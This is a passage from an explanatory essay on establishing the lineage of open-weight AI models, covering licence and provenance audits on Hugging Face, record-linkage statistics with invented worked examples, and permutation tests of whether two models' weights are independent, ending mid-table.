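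To trace Packed back to Base in this way, an investigator would need three build attestations, for Packed, Merged and Med. The attestation for Packed would have to list an input with the same digest as the output listed in the attestation for Merged, and so on up the chain. If the person who made Merged published no attestation, the investigator can't trace Packed back any further than Merged, however good the other two attestations are.

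A model's parent is likely to be named in its bill of materials. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean describes the signature as covering integrity and authenticity, the SLSA attestation as covering how the model was built, and the bill of materials as listing datasets and foundation models. A developer can sign all three, but the contents of the bill of materials depend most on the developer's honesty and memory.

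Developers' memory matters because much of this information is hard to recover later. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* argues that developers can often record lineage and training data reliably only while they are training or building the model. It suggests this may require changes to training software such as PyTorch. The project also plans to validate the parents developers declare, which none of the record formats does by itself.

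### How many models declare a parent or a dataset

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face as of 8 August 2025 (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Developers had named a base model for 29.6% of them and training data for 7.1% (136,890).

Practically every model has training data, if only through its parent, so the metadata omits it for about 93% of models, though some developers may have described it in prose. But a model trained from random weights has no parent to declare. The 70.4% without a declared base model include both these models and derivatives whose developers left the field blank, and nobody knows the proportions. An empty `base_model` field is therefore weak evidence that a model has no parent, and 70.4% overstates the share of models with an undeclared parent. The 7.1% that declare training data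 also depends on when and how one counts, since Jewitt and colleagues cite another estimate, of about 14%, by Pepe and colleagues.

In the same audit, Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text in 171 of 4,077 models (4.2%). This percentage can't be applied to all models on Hugging Face, because the 4,077 are about 0.2% of those on the site and are more popular and better documented than most. Each was labelled with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause), which allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the licence text and copyright notice. Each also belonged to a complete chain, with a declared training dataset upstream, an application on GitHub downstream, and permissive labels on the dataset, model and application.

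Only 3.2% of these models had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations, seven had both.

Missing notices matter for lineage as well as copyright, because a notice copied from an earlier model is a clue to where the later one came from. Jewitt and colleagues traced models with complete notices into applications and found the notice still present in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). From datasets to models, the notice was still present in 16 of 58 cases. An investigator who searches for an upstream owner's name will therefore usually find nothing, even when the owner supplied a complete notice.

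### What happens to licences downstream

Licences often change downstream. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, covered 364,917 datasets, 1,627,519 models and 136,375 GitHub repositories. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. At this step, developers kept licences written specially for machine learning, which often prohibit certain uses, only 0.4% of the time, compared with 91.9% for permissive licences.

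*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Of the 87,639 chains with a known licence at every point, 37.5% lost at least one category of licence along the way. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category with heavier obligations survived less than 7% of the time.

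The 62.3% is a share of chains, so a popular dataset counts many times. ImageNet-1K, a collection of images with no declared licence, leads to 243 models and 1,709 applications. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on unlicensed data. Fixing the records of a few datasets would therefore solve much of the problem. The audit counts vague labels such as "other" as no licence, which may make the total too high.

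For machine-learning licences, this audit found a survival rate of 4.2% from model to application, about ten times the 2025 figure. The two audits selected their chains differently, and the later one allowed for several licences on one model, which may explain the gap. The share of models that include their licence text is also 4.2%, but this is a coincidence. Both survival rates are very low, and I would not treat the difference between them as evidence of improvement.

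A model can have the wrong licence and still disclose its lineage. The text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label and declares 21 training datasets. Nine of these have no licence, and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. This makes the label legally questionable, but the list still gives investigators a starting point for establishing which data went into the model.

A declared license can also be false. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT license label although the rights holders had given no permission. Every developer who copied that label repeated a false statement.

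### How far the evidence reaches down a chain

The licence audits followed chains of only two steps. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied many generations of models in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. In October 2025 they collected all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face and extracted 1,033,781 parent-to-child links from metadata, model cards and repository names. The matching produced some errors, and the study left out datasets.

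Xu and colleagues measured ethical-use restrictions, such as a ban on using the model for surveillance or weapons. A program scored each licence for prohibitions combined with words for harmful uses. On 200 licences that a person and a language model had also labelled, the program correctly identified 81 of the 89 with restrictions and wrongly flagged three of the other 111. They then traced 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps down, from the 1,916 restricted models at the top of their family trees.

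The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, so after *h* steps it was roughly 2^(−*h*/1.31). That is about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. The fit is close (*R*² = 0.98), and the decline is broadly similar in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

A missing restriction is not always a problem for an auditor, who may be able to see exactly where a developer dropped it. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked whether the public evidence was enough to reach any conclusion about a model. They sorted the descendants into four states:

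- **Undecidable, missing:** the model has no usable licence information of its own.
- **Undecidable, ambiguous:** the model has a licence, but an ancestor's is missing, or the model merges restricted and unrestricted parents with too little evidence to reconcile them.
- **Inconsistent:** the model has a permissive licence although an ancestor's licence requires restrictions to pass to derivatives.
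- **Decidable:** none of these problems applies.

The auditable share is everything outside the first two states. An inconsistent model counts as auditable because the auditor can see the contradiction.

One blank field can affect many models under these rules. If Base in the invented graph has a restrictive licence and Med's developer states none, Med is "missing". Merged and Packed are then "ambiguous", even if their own developers fill in every field.

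The auditable share falls from 100% at the source to 38% after one step. It recovers to more than half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then drops to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. (These figures count each model once, while the halving rate counts every pairing of a source with a descendant, so the two can't be compared directly.)

Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the point where the share first falls to 20% or less, and place it at seven generations. A threshold of 10% also gives seven and 30% gives six, but 40% gives only one. The seven-generation figure therefore makes the record sound better than it is, because most first-generation descendants are already undecidable.

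Ambiguous cases become more common further down the lineage even among models that do have a licence, so missing information isn't the only cause. Xu and colleagues also looked at 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent. Developers gave the merged model a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when the parents' terms conflicted, and in 4.5% when all the parents with a known status were restricted. After matching for several other differences, the gap was 2.3 percentage points. That gap is small, and changing habits over time might explain part of it, because the matching widened the difference in model age.

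### What these figures measure

Xu and colleagues studied one platform at one point in time, so they can't tell whether the record is getting better or worse, or whether it is better on other sites. They also measured licence evidence in public documents, but a legal obligation can remain after the evidence for it disappears.

For someone trying to establish lineage, the more important limit is that the study starts from links its researchers had already found. They know that the models seven steps down are descendants, but they usually can't determine which restrictions apply to them. The 9% is therefore not the share of seventh-generation models whose ancestry an investigator could establish, which might be higher or lower. The study also omits derivatives that nobody declared and whose names and descriptions give no hint of their origin.

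The definition of "missing" may also be a little too broad. Xu and colleagues treat a licence as known only if it contains ethical restrictions or matches a recognised permissive licence, so a clear non-commercial licence without ethical restrictions would seem to count as missing. The effect is probably small, because in the 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, only about 4% of the models with licence information had non-commercial, share-alike or copyleft licences.

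### The comparison with Python packages

Software developers also build on each other's work in long chains, so Xu and colleagues ran a similar analysis on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivatives to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL).

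The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth step. An exponential curve fits these numbers badly (*R*² = 0.13), with a nominal half-life of 6.74 steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that openness alone doesn't cause the collapse they found on Hugging Face. A Python package lists its dependencies in a file that other software reads, so the information remains available without anyone restating it.

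This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it well. On PyPI, they measured how strict the known licences were and excluded packages with no identifiable licence. On Hugging Face, missing licences were the main reason for the collapse. A better comparison would count missing licences in both places. The gap would probably still be large, judging by figures that Jewitt and colleagues cite. About 13% of PyPI packages have incomplete licence information, while 65% of Hugging Face models have no recognisable licence tag.

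At the sixth step, the PyPI average jumps to 0.78. Xu and colleagues dismiss this as noise because only 80 packages remain. Sampling noise alone looks like a poor explanation, though, because the 95% interval they report for that step, 0.70 to 0.87, lies entirely above the fifth step's, 0.38 to 0.46. The 80 packages may be unusual in some way, for instance if many belong to one project.

### Would compulsory disclosure help?

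Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a platform could impose on models with missing licences. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest known licence among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits a licence only if all its ancestors' known licences agree. Under the third, called mandatory declaration, it inherits a licence where possible, and otherwise the platform assigns it a restrictive one.

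They varied enforcement (the share of models with missing licences that the rule reaches) and ran each simulation 500 times. The table gives the average governance horizon in steps, with the range that covers 95% of runs.

| Enforcement | Inherit the strictest licence | Inherit only if ancestors agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 (7 to 7) | 7.0 (7 to 7) | 7.3 (7 to 9) |
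| 50% | 7.0 (7 to 7) | 7.0 (7 to 7) | 8.5 (7 to 13) |
| 75% | 8.5 (7 to over 30) | 8.4 (7 to over 30) | 19.8 (8 to over 30) |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Partial enforcement achieves so little because a single ancestor with a missing licence is enough to make a model ambiguous. Suppose a model has three such ancestors, and a rule fixes each one independently with probability *e*. The chance that it fixes all three is *e*³, which is 12.5% at 50% enforcement and 42% at 75%.

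Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of mandatory declaration to "orphans", models that have no licence and no ancestor with a known one to inherit. Every descendant in their main analysis has a restricted source above it, so none is an orphan. Orphans must therefore enter from outside that group, for example as the second parent in a merge, and they make every model below them ambiguous. Inheritance rules can't give orphans a licence at any level of enforcement. Since full enforcement of those rules still extends the horizon past 30 steps, orphans presumably affect only some of the descendants.

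The average of 19.8 steps at 75% enforcement needs some caution because runs in which the horizon passed 30 raise it, and the single point estimate in the same results is nine steps. A platform that required declaration and enforced it for three quarters of its models might gain two steps or more than twenty, depending on which models it missed.

The simulation also assumes that every new entry is correct. When the platform gives an orphan a restrictive licence by default, the model becomes decidable, but its real terms remain unknown. That default may be sensible for restrictions, where caution does relatively little harm. A default would not work for parentage, because no parent is safe to assume. A developer required to name a parent can still enter the wrong one.

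Xu and colleagues recommend keeping disclosure but adding mechanisms that keep the information attached when one model is derived from another, such as cryptographic attestations, licence information embedded in the weights, and registries that platforms enforce. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are at an early stage. A registry would stop later developers from dropping a parent that an earlier developer had declared. But if it accepted the uploader's first entry without checking the weights, it would also preserve a false parent.

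## Linking the records and estimating the errors

Suppose a model card says "fine-tuned from Base-7B" and gives no link. Hugging Face might hold the original Base-7B, several copies that other people uploaded, a quantized version, and an unrelated model with the same name. The investigator has to decide which one the card refers to. If the card names no parent, the investigator has to pick one using other clues, such as the tokenizer or the number and width of the layers.

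Statisticians call this problem record linkage, which means deciding from imperfect clues whether two records belong together. They first developed methods for it for records about people. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) describes the first automatic version, from 1959, in which Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. No single item on the records was entirely reliable, but combining them was enough to find about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of the links were wrong.

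The same mathematics can be used to decide whether a name refers to a particular model and whether one model is the parent of another. The second question is harder in one respect because parentage, unlike a match between two records of the same person, has a direction. A shared tokenizer doesn't show which model is the parent.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The standard model comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* of 1969. For each pair of records, the investigator makes several comparisons and lists the results in a comparison vector. For a child model and a candidate parent, the vector might show that the names and tokenizers agree but the layer shapes disagree.

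Each comparison has two probabilities. The *m* probability is how often it agrees when the candidate is the parent, and the *u* probability is how often it agrees when the candidate is not. Agreement multiplies the odds of a link by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). The weight of each result is the base-2 logarithm of its multiplier, which is log₂(*m*/*u*) for an agreement. The weights of all the comparisons are added together, and each extra point doubles the odds.

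Agreement on a rare value has a higher weight because *u* is smaller. Fellegi and Sunter showed this for surnames, and it should also hold for models. A card that mentions "AceReason-Nemotron-7B" narrows the search far more than one that mentions "chat-7b".

A missing value normally gets a weight of zero. *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (Haque and Mengersen, 2020) justifies this by assuming that values go missing at random, equally often in true and false matches. That assumption is doubtful for AI models, since a developer may leave out a model's parent precisely because the model has one.

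The investigator then sets two thresholds. Pairs scoring above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and a person reviews the pairs in between. The false-link rate, μ, is the share of unrelated pairs that this rule links, and the missed-link rate, λ, is the share of related pairs that it rejects. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen μ and λ, ranking pairs by *m*/*u* leaves the fewest for review.

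### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an investigator has 5,001 candidates for the parent of one model, and exactly one is right. Before the investigator looks at any clues, the odds for each candidate are 1 to 5,000. This example is invented, including the figures in this table.

| Clue | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child's name or card mentions the candidate's name | 0.7 | 0.001 | 9.5 | −1.7 |
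| Same tokenizer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| Same layer shape | 0.98 | 0.02 | 5.6 | −5.6 |

If all three agree, the ratios are 700, 19 and 49, which multiply to about 652,000. Dividing by 5,000 gives odds of about 130 to 1 that the candidate is the parent, or a probability of 99.2%.

The name is a lopsided clue. It adds 9.5 points when it agrees but costs only 1.7 when it doesn't, because 30% of true children in this example never mention their parent. With thresholds at 12 and 0, the possible results are:

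| Result | Total weight | Odds of a true link | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 19.3 | 130 to 1 | Link |
| Only the tokenizer disagrees | 10.8 | 1 to 2.8 | Review |
| Only the name disagrees | 8.1 | 1 to 18 | Review |
| Only the layer shape disagrees | 8.1 | 1 to 18 | Review |
| At least two disagree | −0.4 or lower | 1 to 6,500 at best | No link |

The rule links about 65% of true parents, sends 33% to review and rejects 2%. It also links one unrelated pair in a million. If the investigator repeats the exercise for 1,000 models, there will be five million unrelated pairs, so the rule should produce about 652 true links and five false ones. The review pile would hold about 5,700 pairs, about 330 of them true parents.

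### Clues that repeat each other

Multiplying the three ratios assumes that the clues are independent of one another, both when the candidate is the parent and when it isn't. Fellegi and Sunter made the same assumption when matching records of people. For example, they assumed that if two records belong to different people, the names are no more likely to match when the addresses do.

Tokenizers and layer shapes probably break this assumption. A developer who copies a published design may well copy its tokenizer too, so two unrelated models with the same layer shape are more likely than usual to share a tokenizer. In the extreme case, the tokenizer adds no evidence once the shape is known. Its ratio is then 1 instead of 19, and the odds fall from 130:1 to about 7:1, a probability of 87%.

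In the batch of 1,000 models, 95% of the unrelated candidates with the right shape would now also share the tokenizer, instead of 5%. The rule would still find 652 true links, but it would make 95 false ones instead of five. The investigator, still using the old figures, would report an error rate of under 1% when the real one was about 13%.

Other fields have dealt with clues that aren't independent for decades. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, point out that given names and surnames aren't independent, and that assuming they are has biased estimates. Binette and Steorts cite several studies in which linkage didn't achieve the error rates the model predicted. For the 1990 US census, staff set thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. But Binette and Steorts also cite a comparison in which allowing for dependence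 made little difference to accuracy when the clues were strong. Dependence can inflate the stated probability of a match without changing which candidate ranks first.

A simple remedy is to treat the tokenizer and layer shape as one clue and count how often unrelated models match on both. Statisticians can also add interactions between clues to the statistical model, but they then have to estimate more quantities. Dasylva and colleagues know of only a handful of studies in fifty years that did this successfully without labelled examples.

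Candidates are not independent of each other either. Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues (2017) note in *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* that the results for some pairs of records often determine the result for another. A model that isn't a merge has only one immediate parent. If someone has uploaded an exact copy of that parent under a similar name, both candidates may agree on all three clues, and the pairwise calculation then gives each a probability of 99.2%, even though at most one can be the parent. Without further evidence, each should get just under 50%.

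### Blocking, and the links it loses

Comparing every pair of models is impractical, since the models in Xu and colleagues' collection alone form about 2.3 trillion pairs. Investigators therefore use blocking, in which they group the records by some feature and compare only records in the same group. They treat pairs in different groups as non-links without examining them.

Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, gives an example in which two files record the same two people differently. Jane Calder in one file is Jane Kalder in the other, at the same address. Heather Porter's postcode is 15236 in one file and 51236 in the other. Grouping records by the first letter of the surname misses the match for Jane, and grouping by postcode misses the match for Heather. Keeping every pair that agrees on either feature finds both matches.

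Layer shape is an obvious feature to group models by. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* quickly compares architectures before running checks that need more computation. But an investigator who discards every pair that fails such a comparison will miss derivatives whose developers added or removed layers.

The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares the weights of two models layer by layer, so both models must have the same number of layers. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B made it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared the two, the tool returned "no match" with a note about the layer counts. They left SOLAR out of their main accuracy figures and reported it separately.

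Murray explains that error rates estimated after blocking apply only to the pairs that blocking kept. If blocking keeps 90% of the true links and the later comparison finds 95% of those, the investigator has found 85.5% of all true links, so reporting 95% for the whole search would overstate the result.

An investigator can estimate how many links blocking lost by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose grouping by name finds 800 true links, grouping by layer shape finds 600, and 480 are in both sets. Grouping by name therefore found 80% of the links that grouping by shape found. If it found 80% of all true links, the total is 800/0.8 = 1,000. The two groupings together found 920, so about 80 are missing.

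Dasylva and colleagues consider this method hard to use in practice, because it needs two independent features and a reliable check of every match. For AI models, the estimate of missing links would probably be too low, because a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can change both its name and shape. Links that neither search can find don't affect the overlap.

### How errors grow

A lineage may have several links, and it is correct only if every link is correct. If five links each have a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the whole lineage has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of being correct.

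Errors in one chain may well occur together, for instance if one developer made several of the models and described them all in the same misleading way. The chance that all five links are correct is 95% if they are always right or wrong together, and 75% if no two errors ever fall in the same chain. Assuming independence is therefore fairly cautious for the links in a chain, but it can produce serious overconfidence when applied to clues about a single link.

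Testing more candidates increases the chance of a false match. Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, and an investigator tries it on 150 candidate parents, none of which is the real one. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%, and the average number of false matches is 1.5. If many of the candidates are closely related to each other, false matches will tend to occur together, so the chance of getting any is lower but the average stays the same.

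Good tests have false-match rates below 1%. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that a screening test comparing models' outputs found 146 of 160 true links between a derivative and its original model, and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that false-match rate, about 0.04%, the chance of at least one false match among 150 candidates is about 6%. But the rate is based on only one error, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.2%, which would raise the chance to about 26%.

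In the same results, 99.3% of the reported links are correct. This share, called the precision, depends on the experiment's ratio of 15 unrelated pairs to each true one. If there were 5,000 wrong candidates for each true parent, the test would make an average of 0.91 true matches and about two false ones per parent, and its precision would fall to about 30%. An investigator should therefore check how many candidates a published precision is based on.

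Binette, York and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, found the same problem in patent records, where a program has to work out which patents belong to the same inventor. In a small experiment, they scored a program on samples of inventors. The estimated precision was usually close to 100% and never below 80%, but the true figure for the whole dataset was 52%. The program's typical mistake was to confuse two people with similar names, and a small sample seldom contains both.

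False links also distort any research that uses the graph. Suppose 80% of a base model's true descendants have a certain flaw, compared with 10% of other models. If a fifth of the supposed descendants are falsely linked to the base model, a researcher will find the flaw in 66% of them and conclude that models inherit it less reliably than they do. Briscolini and colleagues describe the same effect in regression, where false links make the relationship between two variables look weaker than it is.

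### Estimating error rates without full ground truth

Nobody has a complete and correct list of which models descend from which, so investigators have to estimate *m*, *u* and the error rates without one. The observed pairs are a mixture of true links and unrelated pairs. Without any labelled examples, a program can search for the values that best explain how often each comparison vector occurs in that mixture. It starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each pair is a link, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats.

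This depends heavily on the clues being independent, which can't be checked with only three clues. Three yes-or-no clues produce eight possible vectors, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: three *m* values, three *u* values and the share of pairs that are true links. It can therefore usually fit the data exactly, so a good fit is not evidence that the clues are independent.

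The alternative is to check a sample by hand. A simple random sample of pairs is nearly useless, because at odds of 1 to 5,000 a sample of 1,000 pairs would probably contain no true links. Sampling separately from each comparison vector, or from each score range, and counting how many pairs are true links works better. This gives the probability of a link for each group without assuming independence. The investigator then weights each group by its size.

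Binette and colleagues sampled people instead of pairs. Two staff members independently tried to find every patent by each of 100 inventors. They started from the program's answers and kept them if they found no mistake, so the estimates may be slightly optimistic. The same risk arises when an auditor starts with the parent model a developer declared and looks for reasons to doubt it.

### How Xu and colleagues extracted a million links

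Xu and colleagues used this kind of matching to build the largest lineage graph discussed so far, with fixed rules rather than weights. Their program first read the structured metadata and kept every parent named there. It then searched the text of the model cards for links and phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and checked repository names for endings such as "-GGUF", which usually indicate a quantized copy.

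Next, the program tried to match each name to a model. It looked for an exact match among the names in the collection, then tried approximate matches by adding the prefixes of well-known organisations and standardising the endings. It discarded names it still couldn't match, so a reference to a private or deleted parent would disappear from the graph.

Other rules removed likely mistakes. A card often mentions rival models in a table of test scores, so the program ignored such tables. If a quantized model had several possible parents, the program kept only the one with the most similar name. It also gave each link a type, such as fine-tune, adapter or merge, and chose the more specific type when the evidence conflicted.

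To check the results, Xu and colleagues sampled 417 repositories: 197 with common types of derivation, 110 with rare types and 110 with no parent. They included a larger share of repositories with rare types than a random sample would contain, then reweighted the results to match the population. Each sampled repository counts *N*/*n* times, where *N* is the number of repositories in its group and *n* is the number sampled from that group.

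After reweighting, precision was 94.2%, and recall, the share of true links that the program found, was 93.8%. When the type of derivation also had to be right, precision fell to 84.7% and recall to 84.4%. If errors are independent, a chain of five links has a 74% chance of being entirely right at 94.2% precision and a 44% chance at 84.7%. The lower figures matter if a rule treats distillation or merging differently from fine-tuning.

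The reference answers in this check came from a language model, GPT-5, which read each repository's tags, metadata and model card. The check therefore measures how well the program reads the declared record, and provides little evidence of whether that record is true. If a developer named the wrong parent, both the program and GPT-5 would probably accept it. If a developer concealed the parent, both would find none, and the missed link wouldn't reduce recall.

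Xu and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-5.4, repeat the task on 60 of the repositories. It gave exactly the same answer for 53, including all 16 with no parent. Most of the seven disagreements were about the type of derivation or the exact form of a name, and only two were about whether the evidence supported a parent. This suggests the task is fairly clear, though both models are from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

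Xu and colleagues report a true-negative rate of 68.9%, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. It would normally mean that the program wrongly assigned a parent to 31% of the models without one. They found about 1.03 million links among 2.14 million models, so at least 1.1 million models had no parent in the graph. If the recall is right, nearly all of these have no declared parent. They would then be 68.9% of all the models without a declared parent, and the other 31.1% would account for more than 450,000 false links, but a precision of 94.2% allows only about 60,000. The figures may describe different populations, or the study may define a true negative differently. Until that is clear, it would be unwise to apply the 94.2% to a model that may have no parent.

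### When a test makes no errors

A sample with no errors can make an estimate look certain when the sample was just too small to include any. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) describes simulations in which some samples contained no missed links, so the estimated recall was 100% with a standard deviation of zero.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 107 unrelated pairs and found no false links. If the true false-link rate is *p* and the pairs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁷. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.8%, so the true rate could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. At a rate of 2.8%, a search through 150 unrelated candidates would have about a 98.5% chance of producing at least one false link.

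Bin Adil and Aamir reused the same 13 derivatives and eight base models to form all 107 pairs, so the pairs weren't independent either. If they contained only as much information as 21 independent pairs, the upper limit would be about 13%. The researchers also left out wrong parents from the same family as the right one, because those models are related to the child. That is reasonable for a test of relatedness, but it means the 107 pairs don't show how often the tool picks the wrong member of a family.

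The tool also identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives. By the same calculation, its true success rate on similar models could be as low as 79%. Bin Adil and Aamir interpret their results as "no errors at this scale", which is about right.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, allow for this uncertainty when they set their threshold. They train a hidden pattern into a model and later look for it in a suspect model's answers. They assume that the pattern turns up by accident in 2.95% of answers, which is the 95% upper limit for zero errors in 100 trials. At that rate, 100 answers from an innocent model would produce about three accidental detections on average. They require more than 22 detections to keep the chance of a false accusation below one in 1,000, whereas a single detection would have been enough if they had assumed an accidental rate of zero.

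## Testing whether two sets of weights are independent

If the weights of both models are available, a statistical test can set the rate of false links in advance, whereas an investigator who links records has to estimate the error rate from a sample. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. The test's null hypothesis is that the models are statistically independent, with separate random starting weights.

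### Shuffling the hidden units

A language model is a stack of blocks, and most blocks contain a small network with thousands of hidden units. Each unit takes the network's input, a list of numbers *x*, and computes one number from it. In the design that Llama and many other models use, the network computes

*f*(*x*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ (*Ux*)).

The tables *G* ("gate") and *U* ("up") each have one row per hidden unit. The function σ acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. *D* ("down") has one column per unit and combines the results into the output.

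The order of the units is arbitrary. If someone moves unit 1 to position 500 in all three tables and shifts the others to make room, the model still gives the same answers. But fine-tuning changes a unit's weights without moving it, so unit 500 in a derivative still corresponds to unit 500 in its parent. Independent models have no such correspondence.

The test looks for it in four steps:

1. Measure how well the two models' weights match, position by position.
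2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and measure again.
3. Repeat this until there are *T* shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies that match the other model at least as well as the unshuffled version did. If there are *K* of them, the p-value is (*K* + 1)/(*T* + 1).

### A layer with four units

Suppose Base, Med and Other, from the invented lineage graph, each have one layer of four hidden units with one weight per unit.

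| Model | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Med | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Other | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The squared differences between Base and Med add up to 0.04. Four units have only 24 possible orders, so an investigator can try them all. The smallest total among the other 23 orders is 0.10, which comes from swapping Base's units 2 and 4. The real order therefore ranks first out of 24, and the p-value is 1/24, or about 4.2%. The total between Base and Other is 2.46, and 11 of the other 23 orders give a smaller total, so the p-value is 12/24, or 50%.

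A test on two four-unit models cannot give a p-value below 0.042. Real layers have far more units (14,336 in each block of Llama 3.1-8B), so the number of shuffles sets the limit. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001, even if one file is an exact copy of the other.

To keep the chance of any false link among 150 candidate parents below 1%, an investigator could require a p-value of 0.01/150 for each. Because of the floor on p-values, that takes at least 14,999 shuffles per candidate, and each shuffle requires comparing billions of weights again.

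### Why the p-value is exact

The p-value depends on two assumptions about the model whose units the investigator shuffles. One is that its starting weights came from a distribution in which every order of the same units was equally likely. Developers usually satisfy this by drawing the starting weights independently from one distribution. Some starting schemes add constraints that make the weights depend on each other, but *Exchangeability in Neural Network and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (2025) points out that every order remains equally likely under these too.

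The other assumption is that training treats the units alike. If the developer had shuffled the units' starting weights and run the same training, the finished model would have been the same, with its units shuffled in the same way. Standard training algorithms such as Adam satisfy this because they update a unit's weights without regard to its position. Setting each unit's learning rate according to its position would break the assumption. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, breaks the strict version, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-value remains valid if the random choice favours no unit. They also note that language-model developers seldom use dropout now.

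Given both assumptions, the same training could just as easily have produced any shuffled copy of Base. If Med is independent of Base, nothing makes it resemble the real Base more than it resembles the copies, so the real Base is equally likely to take any rank among the *T* + 1 versions. With 99 shuffles, an independent pair has exactly a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01.

The argument takes the training data as fixed, so it holds for any data, even when two models are trained on identical text. Shared data therefore can't raise the rate of false links, although it can when an investigator compares outputs.

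Only one of the two models has to satisfy the test's assumptions, so a licensor can shuffle its own model, whose training it knows, and rely on the p-value without trusting whoever made the suspect model. But the guarantee limits only false links, and the test may still miss real ones.

### Matching units instead of shuffling them

Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version that needs no shuffles. It compares every hidden unit in one model with every hidden unit in the other by cosine similarity, which for two rows *a* and *b* is *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|). The similarity is 1 if the rows are proportional with the same sign, and close to 0 for most unrelated rows. A standard algorithm then pairs each unit with exactly one unit in the other model to maximize the total similarity.

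In related models, unit 1 should usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In independent models, the pairing is equally likely to be any order, by the same argument as before. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*h*(*h*² − 1)),

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with its own number, *r* is 1. For a random pairing, *r* is usually near 0.

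A formula converts *r* and *h* into a p-value, using the *t*-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom. In a layer of 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.1 has a p-value below 10⁻²². The formula is an approximation that works well for large layers. For a perfectly matched layer of four units, it gives a p-value of zero, although the true p-value is 1/24. It is also least reliable for very small p-values, so there is little point in comparing them with each other.

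Each block's units can be shuffled without affecting the other blocks, so the blocks give independent p-values. Zhu and colleagues combine these using Fisher's method. For a model with *L* blocks, they sum −2 ln *p* over the blocks and compare the total to a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom. A slight correspondence in every block can therefore add up to strong evidence.

### Results on 21 models

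Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the same layout as the 7-billion-weight version of Llama. The models belong to six families and form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. The researchers ran the shuffle test with 99 shuffles and ran the matching test twice, once on the weights in *U* and once on activations, the values the hidden units take when the model processes an input. The table shows p-values for some of the pairs that include Llama 2.

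| Compared with Llama 2 | Related? | Shuffle test | Matching, weights | Matching, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
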